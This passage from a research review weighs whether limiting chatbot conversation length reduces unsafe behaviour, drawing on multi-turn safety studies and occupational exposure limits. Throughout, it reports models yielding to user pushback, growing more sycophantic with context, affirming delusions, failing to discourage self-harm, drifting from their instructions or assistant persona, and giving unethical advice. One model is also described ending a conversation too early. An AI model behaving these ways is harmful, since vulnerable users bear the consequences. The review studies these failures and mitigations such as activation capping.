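If pressure drives much of the rise, it should have an effect even among conversations of the same length. Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SAFE-Teen*, using simulated teenagers aged 13 to 17 who sought help or advice. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, which the team developed into 983 variants. The simulated teenagers held 32,555 conversations of up to 20 turns with 18 chatbots, and a judge model scored the replies on 22 safety criteria.

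At certain points, such as when a chatbot refused a request, the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different response from the teen. The teen might accept the refusal in one copy and push back with emotional pressure in another. The earlier conversation was identical, so any difference between the copies must come from the teen's behavior or from chance.

Pushback raised the failure rate by 11.9 percentage points for help with substance misuse, 11.8 points for giving a mental-health diagnosis and 9.7 points for advice on medication. Declining outside help raised failures to discourage emotional dependence by 17.6 points. These effects are about as large as some of the changes that other studies find over many turns, so if users in a test push harder as the conversation goes on, the failure rate could rise even if length has no effect. However, a teen who keeps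 asking also gives the chatbot more chances to fail on that request.

A system prompt that gave the user's age and told the chatbots to put safety first and avoid encouraging dependence cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. With this prompt, the effect of declining help on emotional dependence almost disappeared, at 1.6 points, but pushback still raised diagnosis failures by 9.9 points. Mock and colleagues don't report failure rates by turn, so SAFE-Teen provides little evidence about where to set a cap. The conversations are also simulated, and the judge was less reliable on the central question than overall. It matched the clinicians' majority view 91% of the time, but most of those decisions were about whether a criterion applied at all. On 58 decisions about replies to which a criterion did apply, agreement was moderate (0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

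### Real conversations that begin well

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, used real messages instead of simulated users. They studied social behaviors that could encourage unhealthy attachment, such as flattery, claims to have feelings and failure to disclose that the user is talking to an AI. From WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, they selected 229 conversations of two to five turns in which ChatGPT's first reply broke none of their rules and a later one broke at least one. They gave 16 models the real conversation up to each user message and judged the models' own replies.

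Violation rates were higher in the longer conversations than in the main test, which covers only opening messages. Grok-4.7 broke 20.1% of the rules checked, compared with 13.8% in the main test, and GPT-6-Astra broke 24.0%, compared with 19.2%. But a model fails a check in a longer conversation if any of its replies breaks the rule, so even a constant risk per reply could produce the increase.

If Grok-4.7 had a constant 13.8% chance of breaking a rule at each reply, independent of its other replies, it would fail about 26% of checks over two replies, which is more than it failed over two to five. The comparison is rough because the two tests use different messages. The researchers also kept only conversations in which ChatGPT started well and then failed, so the set was bound to show ChatGPT deteriorating and may contain later messages that are unusually likely to cause failures.

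The change in ranking is more informative, because all the models answered the same messages. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 ranked fifth and sixth on opening messages but 11th and 14th in the longer conversations, mainly because they used more flattery and artificially human speech there. Huang and colleagues' results are some evidence that certain models deteriorate more than others after the first turn, even when the user isn't trying to provoke them. The effect on the average model is unclear.

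### Long histories and late improvement

Most of these tests end within 20 turns, but some of the most serious reported harms followed hundreds or thousands of messages. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.4 reply to excerpts from the transcripts of 18 people who reported psychological harm linked to chatbots, and varied how much of the earlier conversation the model could see. GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies to users who expressed suicidal thoughts, and in 41.1% when it could see 350 more earlier messages. The effect differed for other behaviors, and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) showed no clear change.

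The self-harm failure rate rose by about 3 points per 100 messages. If the rise was steady, a cap of 30 turns (60 messages) would avoid most of it but would not lower the 30% starting rate.

In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) also gave models a long simulated conversation, this one about the belief that reality is a computer simulation. They compared the models' behavior at the first message, after 50 turns and after all 116. According to 404 Media, GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini had higher risk scores and lower safety scores than the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models differed so much that a curve averaged across them could misrepresent them all.

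In some tests, models became safer as the conversation went on. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) followed models as a simulated user's messages became progressively more psychotic. GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several older Claude models began to treat the messages as signs of illness, but only after a long exchange. A cap that reset the conversation earlier could have prevented that recognition by deleting the messages it depended on. But the paper treats the delay as a failure, since it gave the delusion time to take hold. Claude Haiku 4.5 recognized the problem early, but it recommended ending the conversation before it had done much to help the user question the belief.

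Behavior does not always change in a clear direction over a conversation. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study of seven models in which a user kept repeating the same false statement. The models affirmed it in 0.08% to 12.3% of replies. Some alternated between accepting and rejecting it, so for these models no turn number separates good behavior from bad.

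Some models fail so rarely that a cap can prevent little. *Lost in Delusion*, a 2026 study of multi-turn conversations with increasingly distressed users, found some confirmation of the user's delusion in fewer than 5% of turns from GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The figure was 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and 53 to 61% for three smaller open models. A low average could still hide a cluster of late failures, but that cluster could not be nearly as large at 5% as at 50%.

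Tests may also differ from what users see because researchers usually send messages directly to a model through a programming interface (API), without the system prompts, memory and safety filters that a consumer product may add. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared the API with the consumer product for this reason, using 56 conversations of 20 turns. A developer deciding on a cap would need to measure how behavior changes over the course of conversations in its own product.

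### Curve shapes compared

The studies below differ too much in the outcomes they measure and in how users behave for their failure rates to be compared with each other, but how those rates change over a conversation shows where a cap could have an effect.

| Study | Models | Length | Endpoint | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 9 chatbots | Up to 10 turns | Concerning replies to vulnerable users | Rises on average; four patterns, including recovery |
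| Salmani and Lewis | 3 open models | 6 and 51 replies | Unsafe replies to a persistent harmful request | Steep rise by the sixth reply, then a slower one |
| Jamil and Schmitt | 8 models | 3 turns | Medication guidance for self-treatment | Jumps at turn 2, then partly falls back |
| Mock and colleagues | 18 chatbots | Up to 20 turns | 22 safety criteria for teenagers | Not measured by turn; pushback raises some failures |
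| Huang and colleagues | 16 models | 2 to 5 turns | Behavior that encourages attachment | Not measured by turn; higher total over several replies |
| Moore and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Up to 400 added messages | Behavior linked to delusions and self-harm | Slow rise for some behaviors, none clear for sycophancy |
| *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* | Claude, GPT and Gemini models | Extended conversations | Recognition of psychosis | Late improvement in several models, early in Claude Haiku 4.5 |
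| Study reported by Hedrih | 7 models | Repeated exchanges | Affirming a false claim | Back and forth in some models |

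## Whether length itself causes the misbehavior

Premise 2 of the case for a cap is that length causes the failure rate to rise, but several things increase together as a conversation gets longer. By turn 30, the model has read thousands of tokens (the word pieces it processes), the user has sent 30 messages, the context holds 29 earlier replies, and an hour or more may have passed. Any of these could be the cause, and limiting the wrong one may do little. To isolate the cause, an experiment has to change one of them and hold the others constant.

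| Candidate dose | What the experiment changes | What it holds constant |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | How many messages a text is split into | The text |
| Tokens | How much unrelated text the context holds | The user's request |
| What the user says | The user's latest message | The conversation before it |
| What the assistant has said | The assistant's earlier replies | The user's messages |
| Elapsed time | The pauses between messages | The whole transcript |

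### Distressed users and flattering replies

These doses are hard to separate in records of real conversations because people choose how long to talk. One problem is confounding, since a third factor such as distress could make conversations longer and replies worse. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' audit, chatbots behaved better with psychologically healthy simulated users than with vulnerable ones who had the same six aims. If distressed people also talk for longer, long conversations will have a higher failure rate even if length has no effect.

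Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are distressed and face a 5% chance of a bad reply at every turn, while the other 900 face a 0.5% chance. The failure rate at turn 1 is 0.95%. If 60 distressed users and 40 others are still talking at turn 50, the failure rate at that turn is 3.2%, more than triple the rate at turn 1, although nobody's risk has changed. A cap would not reduce the number of bad replies if the distressed users sent the same messages in new sessions.

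The other problem is reverse causation, in which the misbehavior makes the conversation longer. A flattering reply may keep a user talking, so long conversations would contain more flattery because flattery had prolonged them. A cap could still limit how much flattery such a user receives, but it would not make the assistant's replies less flattering. Both problems could affect logs from users who became delusional. In audits, misbehavior can also shorten conversations. Weilnhammer's simulated users could stop once the chatbot had failed, which made some of the worst conversations shorter.

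Researchers can avoid both problems by keeping the user's message the same and varying the history before it. *DelusionEval* did this with GPT-5.4, which more often failed to discourage self-harm when its context included 350 more messages. The extra context, rather than the kind of person who has long conversations, therefore seems to have caused the rise. But those messages added turns, tokens, user statements and assistant replies together, so the result doesn't show which of these was responsible.

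### Tokens and unrelated text

Adding irrelevant text to the context isolates the effect of length. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents harmful tasks along with up to 200,000 tokens of padding, such as random tokens, fiction or encyclopedia articles. With random padding, refusals became more common in GPT-4.1-nano, became less common in Grok 4 Fast, and did not decrease in GPT-5. Length alone can therefore change safety behavior, but not in a consistent direction. The models also became less competent. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, so some of its extra refusals may have come from confusion rather than caution.

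*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used contexts closer to ordinary chat. The researchers, from MIT and Penn State, had 38 US college students use a chatbot built on GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks. Each student had one continuous conversation, averaging 90 queries and 34,416 tokens. At that rate, 30 turns come to about 11,500 tokens, and Hadeliya's longest padding equals more than 500 turns.

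The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person had done anything wrong. The models answered with no context, with a student's conversation, with a memory profile that condensed what the conversation revealed about the student, or with unrelated synthetic conversations that were as long as the student's but contained nothing about the user. For three of the models, the changes in sycophancy rate, in percentage points, were as follows:

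| Model | Sycophantic with no context | Unrelated text | Student's conversation | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |

Claude Sonnet 4 became 2 points more sycophantic with the student's conversation and 33 points more with the profile. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either.

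On Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini, unrelated text had about as large an effect as the student's own conversation. Zewe, in *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, reports Jain's view that length may sometimes affect sycophancy more than content does. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because it compared some context with none, not long contexts with short ones. The whole increase might come from the first few hundred tokens. The result for Llama 4 Scout is also uncertain, since 55% of the unrelated contexts made the model produce gibberish and the researchers had to discard them.

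The memory profiles are the stronger evidence against the idea that misbehavior depends on the number of tokens. A profile is a condensed version of the conversation, yet it had by far the largest effect on three of the five models. Part of that effect may come from the accompanying instruction to personalize. Even so, a token limit would have little effect on such a profile, and a reset would not remove it if the product stores it as persistent memory.

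Li and colleagues tested this more directly in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* by comparing short and long filler. Replacing the assistant's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" also shortened the context, so in 264 conversations they also tried repeating the word until each replacement was as long as the original reply. Scores rose by 0.069 with the short replacements and by 0.068 with the long ones, so the gain came from removing the content. However, the scores measured task performance, and a test of hostility or sycophancy might have different results.

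Longer text does seem to have more effect when it argues for a position. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, had models read 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens of political writing and asked for their positions before and after. Reading more of the conservative texts generally led to larger shifts, while any shift from the progressive texts tended to come early.

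### Turns and fading instructions

For competence, Laban's test of split instructions isolated the effect of turns, and going beyond two made little difference.

Geng and colleagues came closest to running a similar test for drift. One model spent two to ten rounds trying to change another's position on a moral dilemma or a safety question. The stated positions of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 shifted mostly in the early rounds, but the actions they chose kept shifting in later rounds. A developer that only asked a model for its opinions could miss those later changes in its actions. But every round also brought a new argument, so the experiment does not separate the effect of more turns from the effect of more persuasion.

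In one proposed mechanism, length itself could cause drift by reducing the model's attention to the system prompt. To choose each new token, a model gives every earlier token a weight, called attention. Within each attention head, the part of the model that assigns these weights, they add up to 1, so any weight given to later text is unavailable to the system prompt. If all tokens had equal weight, a 200-token system prompt would receive half the attention in a 400-token context and 2% in a 10,000-token context. As the prompt's share shrinks, its influence on the reply may shrink too.

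Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, tested whether models of that time drifted from their instructions during a conversation. They had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as an instruction to reply only in French. At each round, they replaced the latest message with a test question and checked whether the reply still followed the prompt. Across 200 conversations, the model gradually stopped following its own instructions as the rounds went on and began to follow its partner's.

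They also tracked attention to the system prompt in one attention head of a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B. The prompt's share of attention stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If the head had weighted all tokens equally, the share would have declined smoothly with every token. Their explanation is that a model's own text stays close to what the context already contains, while another speaker's text adds something new. If that is right, a new user message weakens the system prompt more than a long reply does, and the number of turns is a better measure of that weakening than the number of tokens.

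Compliance and attention fell together, but this does not show that one caused the other, and the researchers offered the link only as a hypothesis. They found some support for it when they artificially raised attention to the system prompt. This kept models closer to their instructions, with less loss of performance than under two other methods. Later padding tests by Hadeliya and colleagues also fit the hypothesis. In both models they compared, performance fell faster when the padding came between the task description and the reply than when it came before the task description. Distance from the instructions therefore seems to matter, at least for competence.

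### The assistant's earlier replies

Models tend to continue patterns in their context. If the context holds three questions with rhyming answers, the fourth answer will probably rhyme too. Concessions can work the same way. Once the assistant has granted a request it should have refused, the most natural continuation is to grant the next such request, and each further concession adds another example to imitate.

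*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of imitation in agents, which paid strong attention to their own earlier responses and copied them. In otherwise identical situations, the agents copied more when the context was longer. This is some of the most direct evidence that length strengthens imitation, but it concerns repeated actions, not harmful ones.

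Imitation can preserve good behavior too. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) reports that models hold on to their earlier reasoning about as strongly when it is bad as when it is good. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) measured how often refusals, sycophancy and factual errors carried over from one reply to the next in three open models. Refusals carried over most and factual errors least. On one set of harmful requests, the models refused 90% of the time after refusing the previous request, but only 33% after complying with it. On one set of trivia questions, a model was wrong 44% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

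These figures give a simple model of a conversation. Suppose the first reply is a refusal, and the chances of refusing after a refusal and after a compliant reply both stay constant. The share of replies that comply is then 10% at turn 2 and 21% at turn 5, and it levels off at 23%. A tendency to repeat the previous choice to refuse or comply can therefore produce a steep early rise and then a plateau, much like the curves in some of the controlled tests, even if the turn number has no effect of its own.

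However, Simhi's figures may overstate the carryover. The researchers put similar questions next to each other, and a model might refuse two similar requests in a row because both deserve refusal. Carryover weakened when they shuffled the questions, which fits either explanation.

To find out which replies matter, Li and colleagues took 237 conversations in which splitting up the request had lowered the model's score. They replaced one earlier reply at a time with "Acknowledged" and replayed the rest. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one replacement raised the final score, but most replacements made no difference and about 11% lowered it. The reply's distance from the end of the conversation made almost no difference. Some of the score changes were random, since only 72% of a selected group of replacements had the same kind of effect in all three runs. Still, in a check on 40 conversations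 with one model, the replacements led to higher scores on average than rerunning the conversation unchanged.

These results count against treating all accumulated text as harmful. When the researchers replaced every earlier reply at once, they fixed 303 of 595 failed conversations but caused 195 of 1,329 successful ones to fail. A reset also deletes the user's messages. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) found that replacing each earlier reply in real conversations with a one-sentence summary largely preserved quality, but deleting the whole history lowered it substantially.

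The best evidence that an assistant's earlier replies affect misbehavior still comes from Weilnhammer's rewriting experiments. Correcting one bad reply helped, but much less than a calmer user message did.

### The user's messages and the Assistant Axis

Developers train a model to play one character, a helpful assistant, but the model can play many others. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured how far three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) moved from that character during conversations.

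The researchers first told each model to play 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and bard, and asked the same 240 questions in every role. They recorded the model's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes its replies, and averaged them for each role and for the model's ordinary behavior as an assistant. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average of the roles to the ordinary assistant. A reply's position along it indicates how close the model's internal state is to its usual one. When the researchers pushed the activations away from the assistant end, the models more readily claimed to be someone else, so position along the axis affects behavior.

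Simulated users then held 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas. In coding and writing, the models drifted only slightly and stayed within their normal range. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, they moved far toward the other end. All three models showed this pattern, regardless of which of three other models played the user. The turn limit was the same in all four areas, so the number of turns cannot explain the difference. Fading attention to the system prompt cannot explain it either, because the models had no system prompt.

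The meaning of the user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Requests for technical explanations or limited tasks kept the model near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and demands that it describe its own experience moved it away.

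The model seems to respond mostly to the user's latest message. If each message pushed the model further from its previous position, the message should have predicted the movement better than it did. So a user who reaches a cap and continues the same way in a new conversation may take the model straight back to where it was. But the tenth message of a therapy-like conversation depends on the nine before it, so this result doesn't fully separate the effect of the latest message from that of the history. A cleaner test would send that tenth message in a new session and compare the replies.

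Lu and colleagues tested whether moving away from the assistant persona was linked to harmful replies. They gave the models a role in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Replies near the assistant end were rarely followed by harmful ones. The role also mattered, since a model playing a demon gave more harmful replies than one playing an angel, although both were about equally far from the assistant. This happened within two turns, so a model can leave its usual persona and do harm without a long conversation.

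A longer conversation can even reverse the drift. In one case, the user had Qwen play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and Qwen began giving unethical advice. The user then asked for ordinary explanations and practical guidance, and Qwen's position gradually returned to the normal range. It refused the next harmful request, for help with a fake passport, in half of the repeated runs.

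The researchers also tried holding the model near its usual persona, with a method they call activation capping. Despite the name, it limits the model's internal state and not the length of the conversation. If h is the activation at some point in the model, v is the direction of the Assistant Axis and τ is the lowest position allowed, the method replaces h with

h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along the axis. An activation already above τ stays the same, and one below it moves up to τ. The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of the positions they had recorded across the roles and the ordinary assistant, which was close to the assistant's own average. They applied the method in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

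Activation capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that used a persona to elicit harmful advice. It did not lower overall performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

The researchers also replayed several harmful conversations with activation capping, using the same user messages. Qwen had originally told a user with growing delusions, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind," but with capping it answered more cautiously. Llama had endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind, but with capping its reply treated the message as a sign of serious distress. The conversations were as long as before, which suggests that length does harm only if it changes the model's internal state. However, the 60% figure comes from prompts designed to change the model's persona. The evidence from long conversations is limited to a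 few cases, and none of the models was among the most capable available.

### Where long conversations settle

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, found that conversations between models tend to settle into a stable pattern, which they call an attractor. They had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, either with a copy of themselves or with a different model, and converted each reply into numbers that represent its meaning and style. The finding suggests that behavior does not keep getting worse in very long conversations, as it would if every turn pushed a model further from its intended behavior.

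Debates between copies of the same model started out alike and then moved toward an end region typical of that model. Ko and Geiping support this with a score that compares the distance between different models' endings with the spread of a single model's endings. The score is above 1 for every model, but their formula gives a result above 1 even if two models' endings have the same center. The more convincing evidence is that repeated runs ended in similar regions and that the models also separated when they had no side to argue.

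The partner affected where a conversation ended. When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 24% closer together than when each debated itself. GPT-4.1 nano moved the most toward its partners. Claude Haiku moved the least and made its partners comment more on the conversation itself. Some models moved toward neutral positions, some changed sides, and Grok 4.1 kept a strong position throughout, so the models' opinions did not simply become more extreme.

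A conversation can still settle into an undesirable attractor. Ko and Geiping cite Anthropic's report that copies of Claude Opus 4, left to talk to each other, moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanging symbols in more than 90% of conversations. But if a conversation has settled by turn 15, turn 50 may be no worse than turn 20, and a late cap would prevent little further drift. Human users might keep a conversation from settling, though, because they change the subject, take breaks and bring in new events. The debates also measured style and opinion rather than harm.

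### What a limit should count

Elapsed time is the easiest candidate to rule out as a direct cause. The hours between messages don't change a model's input unless the product writes the time into its context. If a user leaves a session at turn 10 and returns the next morning, the text is the same, so a bad reply is just as likely as before, provided the developer has not changed the product. In Jain's study, the researchers generated the advice from saved conversations after the two weeks had ended, so that time could affect the models only through the saved text. Time can still affect the user, who may be tired or more attached to the assistant by the end of a long night.

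The evidence supports a weaker version of premise 2. Text that builds up over a conversation can make later replies worse, but its content matters more than its length. The user's latest message has the largest measured effect, and the assistant's earlier concessions probably add to it.

If a limit must use a simple count, turns are a better choice than tokens. Each turn adds a message that may pressure the model and a reply that the model may later imitate, whereas a token count also includes pasted documents and long, harmless answers. Someone who uploads a 50,000-token report and asks one question would use more of a token limit than someone who confides in the assistant over 100 turns of the average length in Jain's study.

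Turns are still a crude measure, because 15 turns of coding and 15 turns of therapy-like conversation had very different effects. Counting only turns on subjects where the model is known to drift would be more accurate. It would be better still to count concessions, where the assistant grants something it had refused or affirms a belief it had questioned. That would require software that recognizes concessions reliably, and a user could still provoke a serious failure before the count rose. If the aim is to protect users' sleep or their contact with other people, the limit should count minutes or messages per day across all sessions, because those harms can occur even if the model never drifts.

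## What occupational exposure limits offer and miss

Occupational hygienists, who measure and control hazards at work, have published limits on exposure to chemicals since the 1940s. A developer setting a turn cap from data could borrow several of their methods. But most of these methods assume that the harmful agent stays the same throughout the exposure, and a chatbot changes as a conversation goes on.

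### Choosing a starting dose

A limit begins with a dose-response curve, which shows how the frequency or severity of an effect changes with the amount of exposure. Most of the data come from animal studies, in which researchers give each group a different dose, leave one group unexposed as a control, and compare how many animals in each group develop the effect. For a chatbot, the dose is the number of turns and the effect is measured by the failure rate. Some of the controlled tests have already produced curves like this, so this step can work for chatbots too if the developer decides beforehand what counts as a failure.

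Toxicologists then choose a dose from which to calculate the limit, traditionally the no-observed-adverse-effect level. *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022), written for the European Food Safety Authority, defines this as the highest dose tested without evidence of an adverse effect. Whether a study finds such evidence depends heavily on its size. Suppose no control animals develop tumors. With 10 animals per group, a dose that gives tumors to 3 of them would still count as having no observed effect, because a standard one-sided test at the 5% level is significant only if at least 4 have tumors. With 100 animals per group, 5 are enough.

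Small studies therefore tend to give higher no-effect levels than large ones. More and colleagues put the average effect at the no-effect level at close to 10% for outcomes that are either present or absent. The agency's earlier guidance, *Use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment*, describes a study in which doses of 215 and 419 mg/kg had a statistically significant effect on body weight and a dose of 76 mg/kg did not, so 76 mg/kg was the no-effect level. But the data were compatible with a weight loss of up to 4.7% at that dose.

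Applying this method to chat would be a mistake because small tests can miss failures. If a model fails at turn 30 in 5% of conversations, a test of 20 conversations has a 36% chance of finding no failures at that turn. A developer could therefore justify a longer cap by testing fewer conversations.

The benchmark dose avoids this problem. Toxicologists first choose a small increase in the effect over its background rate, commonly 5% or 10% according to *Review on Predictive Models and Integration Strategies for Holistic Impact Assessment*. They fit several curves to the results at all the doses, average the curves, and find the dose that would produce the chosen increase. They then derive the limit from the lower end of the uncertainty range around that dose. Sparse data widen the range and usually reduce its lower end, so a poor study tends to lead to a stricter limit.

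This is probably the most useful method for chat, and a developer with failure rates for each turn could run the same calculation with turns as the dose. More and colleagues think it can be used in other fields if the curve only rises or only falls and the effect is a change relative to background. The failure rate at turn 1 could serve as the background. However, the curve doesn't always move in one direction. Unsafe medication advice peaked at turn 2 in most of the models that Jamil and Schmitt tested, and some of Weilnhammer's conversations recovered. More and colleagues also wrote their guidance for experiments, in which researchers assign the dose, whereas the users in usage logs choose how long to talk.

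### Uncertainty factors

The starting dose is not yet the limit. Toxicologists divide it by uncertainty factors, which allow for differences between the study and the people who need protection. The practice goes back at least to 1954, when two scientists proposed a hundredfold margin for turning animal results into safe levels of food additives and pesticide residues. Dankovic, Naumann and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Basis of Uncertainty Factors Used in Setting Occupational Exposure Limits*, list five uncertainties that most organizations consider:

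- Humans may be more sensitive than the animals in the study.
- Some people are more sensitive than the average person.
- The study may have found harm even at its lowest dose.
- A short study may miss the effects of long exposure.
- The available studies may have missed the most sensitive effect.

Suppose the starting dose is 30 mg per kilogram of body weight per day. A 70 kg worker would reach it by absorbing 2,100 mg. Dividing that by 10 for differences between animals and humans, and by 3 for differences among workers, leaves 70 mg. If the worker breathes 10 cubic meters of air during a shift and absorbs all of the chemical in it, the limit is 7 mg per cubic meter.

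The choice of uncertainty factors can affect a limit as much as the toxicology does. Dankovic and colleagues list the European Chemicals Agency's default factor for differences among workers as 5 rather than 3, which would lower this limit to 4.2 mg. *The Scientific Basis for Occupational Exposure Limits for Hydrogen Sulphide* compares three expert groups that used nearly the same studies and largely agreed on what those studies showed. The groups still recommended substantially different limits because they applied different uncertainty factors.

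The list of uncertainties is a useful checklist for a turn cap. Simulated users may differ from real ones, some users are more vulnerable than average, and ten-turn tests may miss the effects of months of use. Dankovic and colleagues note that workplace limits are for workers, who are generally healthy adults, while the reference doses of the US Environmental Protection Agency also cover young, elderly and infirm people. A public chatbot's users include teenagers and people in crisis, so they are closer to the population that reference doses cover.

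The safety factors usually used to set exposure limits come from experience with chemicals and don't apply to caps on conversation length. Dividing a cap by 10 assumes that shorter sessions are always safer, which isn't true if the first reply is the riskiest.

### Averages, short-term limits and ceilings

Exposure at work varies during the day, so most chemicals need more than one kind of limit. The most influential list comes from the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a private professional body despite its name. It calls its limits threshold limit values, and ACGIH's *TLV Chemical Substances Introduction* describes three kinds for chemicals in the air:

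- An eight-hour average applies to a normal working day in a 40-hour week. Exposure can go above it for a while if it is low enough at other times.
- A short-term limit applies to the average over any 15 minutes, even if the daily average is acceptable. Exposure between the daily average and the short-term limit should last less than 15 minutes, happen at most four times a day, and have at least an hour between episodes.
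- A ceiling applies at every moment. It suits fast-acting substances, for which a later period of clean air cannot make up for a brief peak.

Many chemicals have a limit on average exposure over eight hours but no short-term limit. For these, ACGIH's rule of thumb is that exposure may exceed three times the eight-hour limit for up to 15 minutes at a time, at most four times a day and an hour apart. A 15-minute exposure should never exceed five times the eight-hour limit.

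Like occupational exposure limits, Bing's original limits covered both a single episode (5 turns per session) and a whole day (50 turns). This structure carries over to AI assistants because a session limit acts on the accumulated context, while a daily limit acts on the user's total exposure. But Bing required no break between sessions, so a user could start the next one immediately. A short-term limit for workers would be much weaker if they could be exposed to the same peak concentration again a minute later.

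A ceiling is harder to apply to turns. A single reply that gives a dangerous drug dose can cause serious harm, and good replies before or after it don't reduce that harm. The natural equivalent is a rule against such replies at any turn.

### Trading noise level against time

The limits for noise show how an allowance can depend on intensity as well as duration. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a US research agency, recommends a limit of 85 dBA over eight hours. The unit dBA is a decibel scale adjusted to the sensitivity of human hearing. For any other level L, the allowed time in hours is

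T = 8 / 2^((L − 85)/3).

At 88 dBA, the exponent is 1 and the allowed time is 4 hours. The allowed time falls to 2 hours at 91 dBA and 15 minutes at 100 dBA. The 3 in the formula is the exchange rate, the increase in decibels that halves the allowed time. A 3-decibel increase roughly doubles the sound's energy, so halving the time keeps the total energy about the same.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces US workplace rules, has a higher limit of 90 dBA and an exchange rate of 5 decibels. AIHA's *Allowable Exposure Time*, from the American Industrial Hygiene Association, gives the levels that use up a full day's allowance under each rule:

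| Time at that level | OSHA limit | NIOSH limit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 90 dBA | 85 dBA |
| 4 hours | 95 dBA | 88 dBA |
| 2 hours | 100 dBA | 91 dBA |
| 1 hour | 105 dBA | 94 dBA |
| 30 minutes | 110 dBA | 97 dBA |
| 15 minutes | 115 dBA | 100 dBA |

The exchange rate matters more as the noise gets louder. At 100 dBA, OSHA allows eight times as much exposure time as NIOSH does. Sound energy rises tenfold from 90 to 100 dBA, but OSHA cuts the allowed time only from eight hours to two, so a worker at 100 dBA may receive 2.5 times as much energy in a day as one at 90 dBA.

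Few workers spend the whole day at one level, so NIOSH's *Criteria for a Recommended Standard* (1998) adds up the parts of the day. If a worker spends C₁ hours at a level with an allowed time of T₁, C₂ hours at a level with an allowed time of T₂, and so on, the daily dose is

D = 100 × (C₁/T₁ + C₂/T₂ + … + Cₙ/Tₙ),

and it should stay below 100. Two hours at 88 dBA contribute 50, and one hour at 91 dBA contributes another 50, so a worker who has done both has used the whole allowance.

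A chat limit could work the same way, because the models in Lu's experiments drifted far more in therapy-like conversations than in coding. If each emotional turn counted as five coding turns, for example, a budget of 100 would allow 100 coding turns, 20 emotional turns, or 50 coding turns and 10 emotional ones. This would interrupt much less ordinary work than a 20-turn cap on every conversation.

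Such a budget would need weights, but chat has no equivalent of the decibel for calculating them. A developer would have to measure the weights for each model and have software classify each turn correctly. The noise formula also doesn't let a quiet hour reduce the dose from the hour before. In one of Lu's conversations, however, ordinary questions gradually brought Qwen back to its normal range, so adding up turns would overstate the risk in a conversation that has calmed down.

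### Haber's rule

The noise limit is a version of an older idea from toxicology. The chemist Fritz Haber, who worked on poison gases in the First World War, proposed that the effect of a gas depends on its concentration multiplied by the time a person breathes it:

C × t = k,

where k is a constant for a given gas and effect. By this rule, 80 parts per million (ppm) for one hour does as much harm as 10 ppm for eight hours. The same reasoning underlies an eight-hour average. Haber's method also has a use in adjusting limits for unusual shifts. ACGIH reports that a model from the University of Montreal and a Quebec research institute uses it, with results close to those of detailed models of the body.

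The rule fails when the body clears a substance as fast as it takes it in, or repairs damage as fast as it occurs, so a low concentration may cause no harm however long the exposure lasts. It can also fail at high concentrations, where a short exposure may overwhelm the body's defenses. ACGIH therefore warns against using another adjustment model to justify exposure at eight times the daily average for one hour followed by seven hours of clean air. Toxicologists often modify the rule by raising concentration to a power. If the power is 2, doubling the concentration cuts the safe time to a quarter rather than half.

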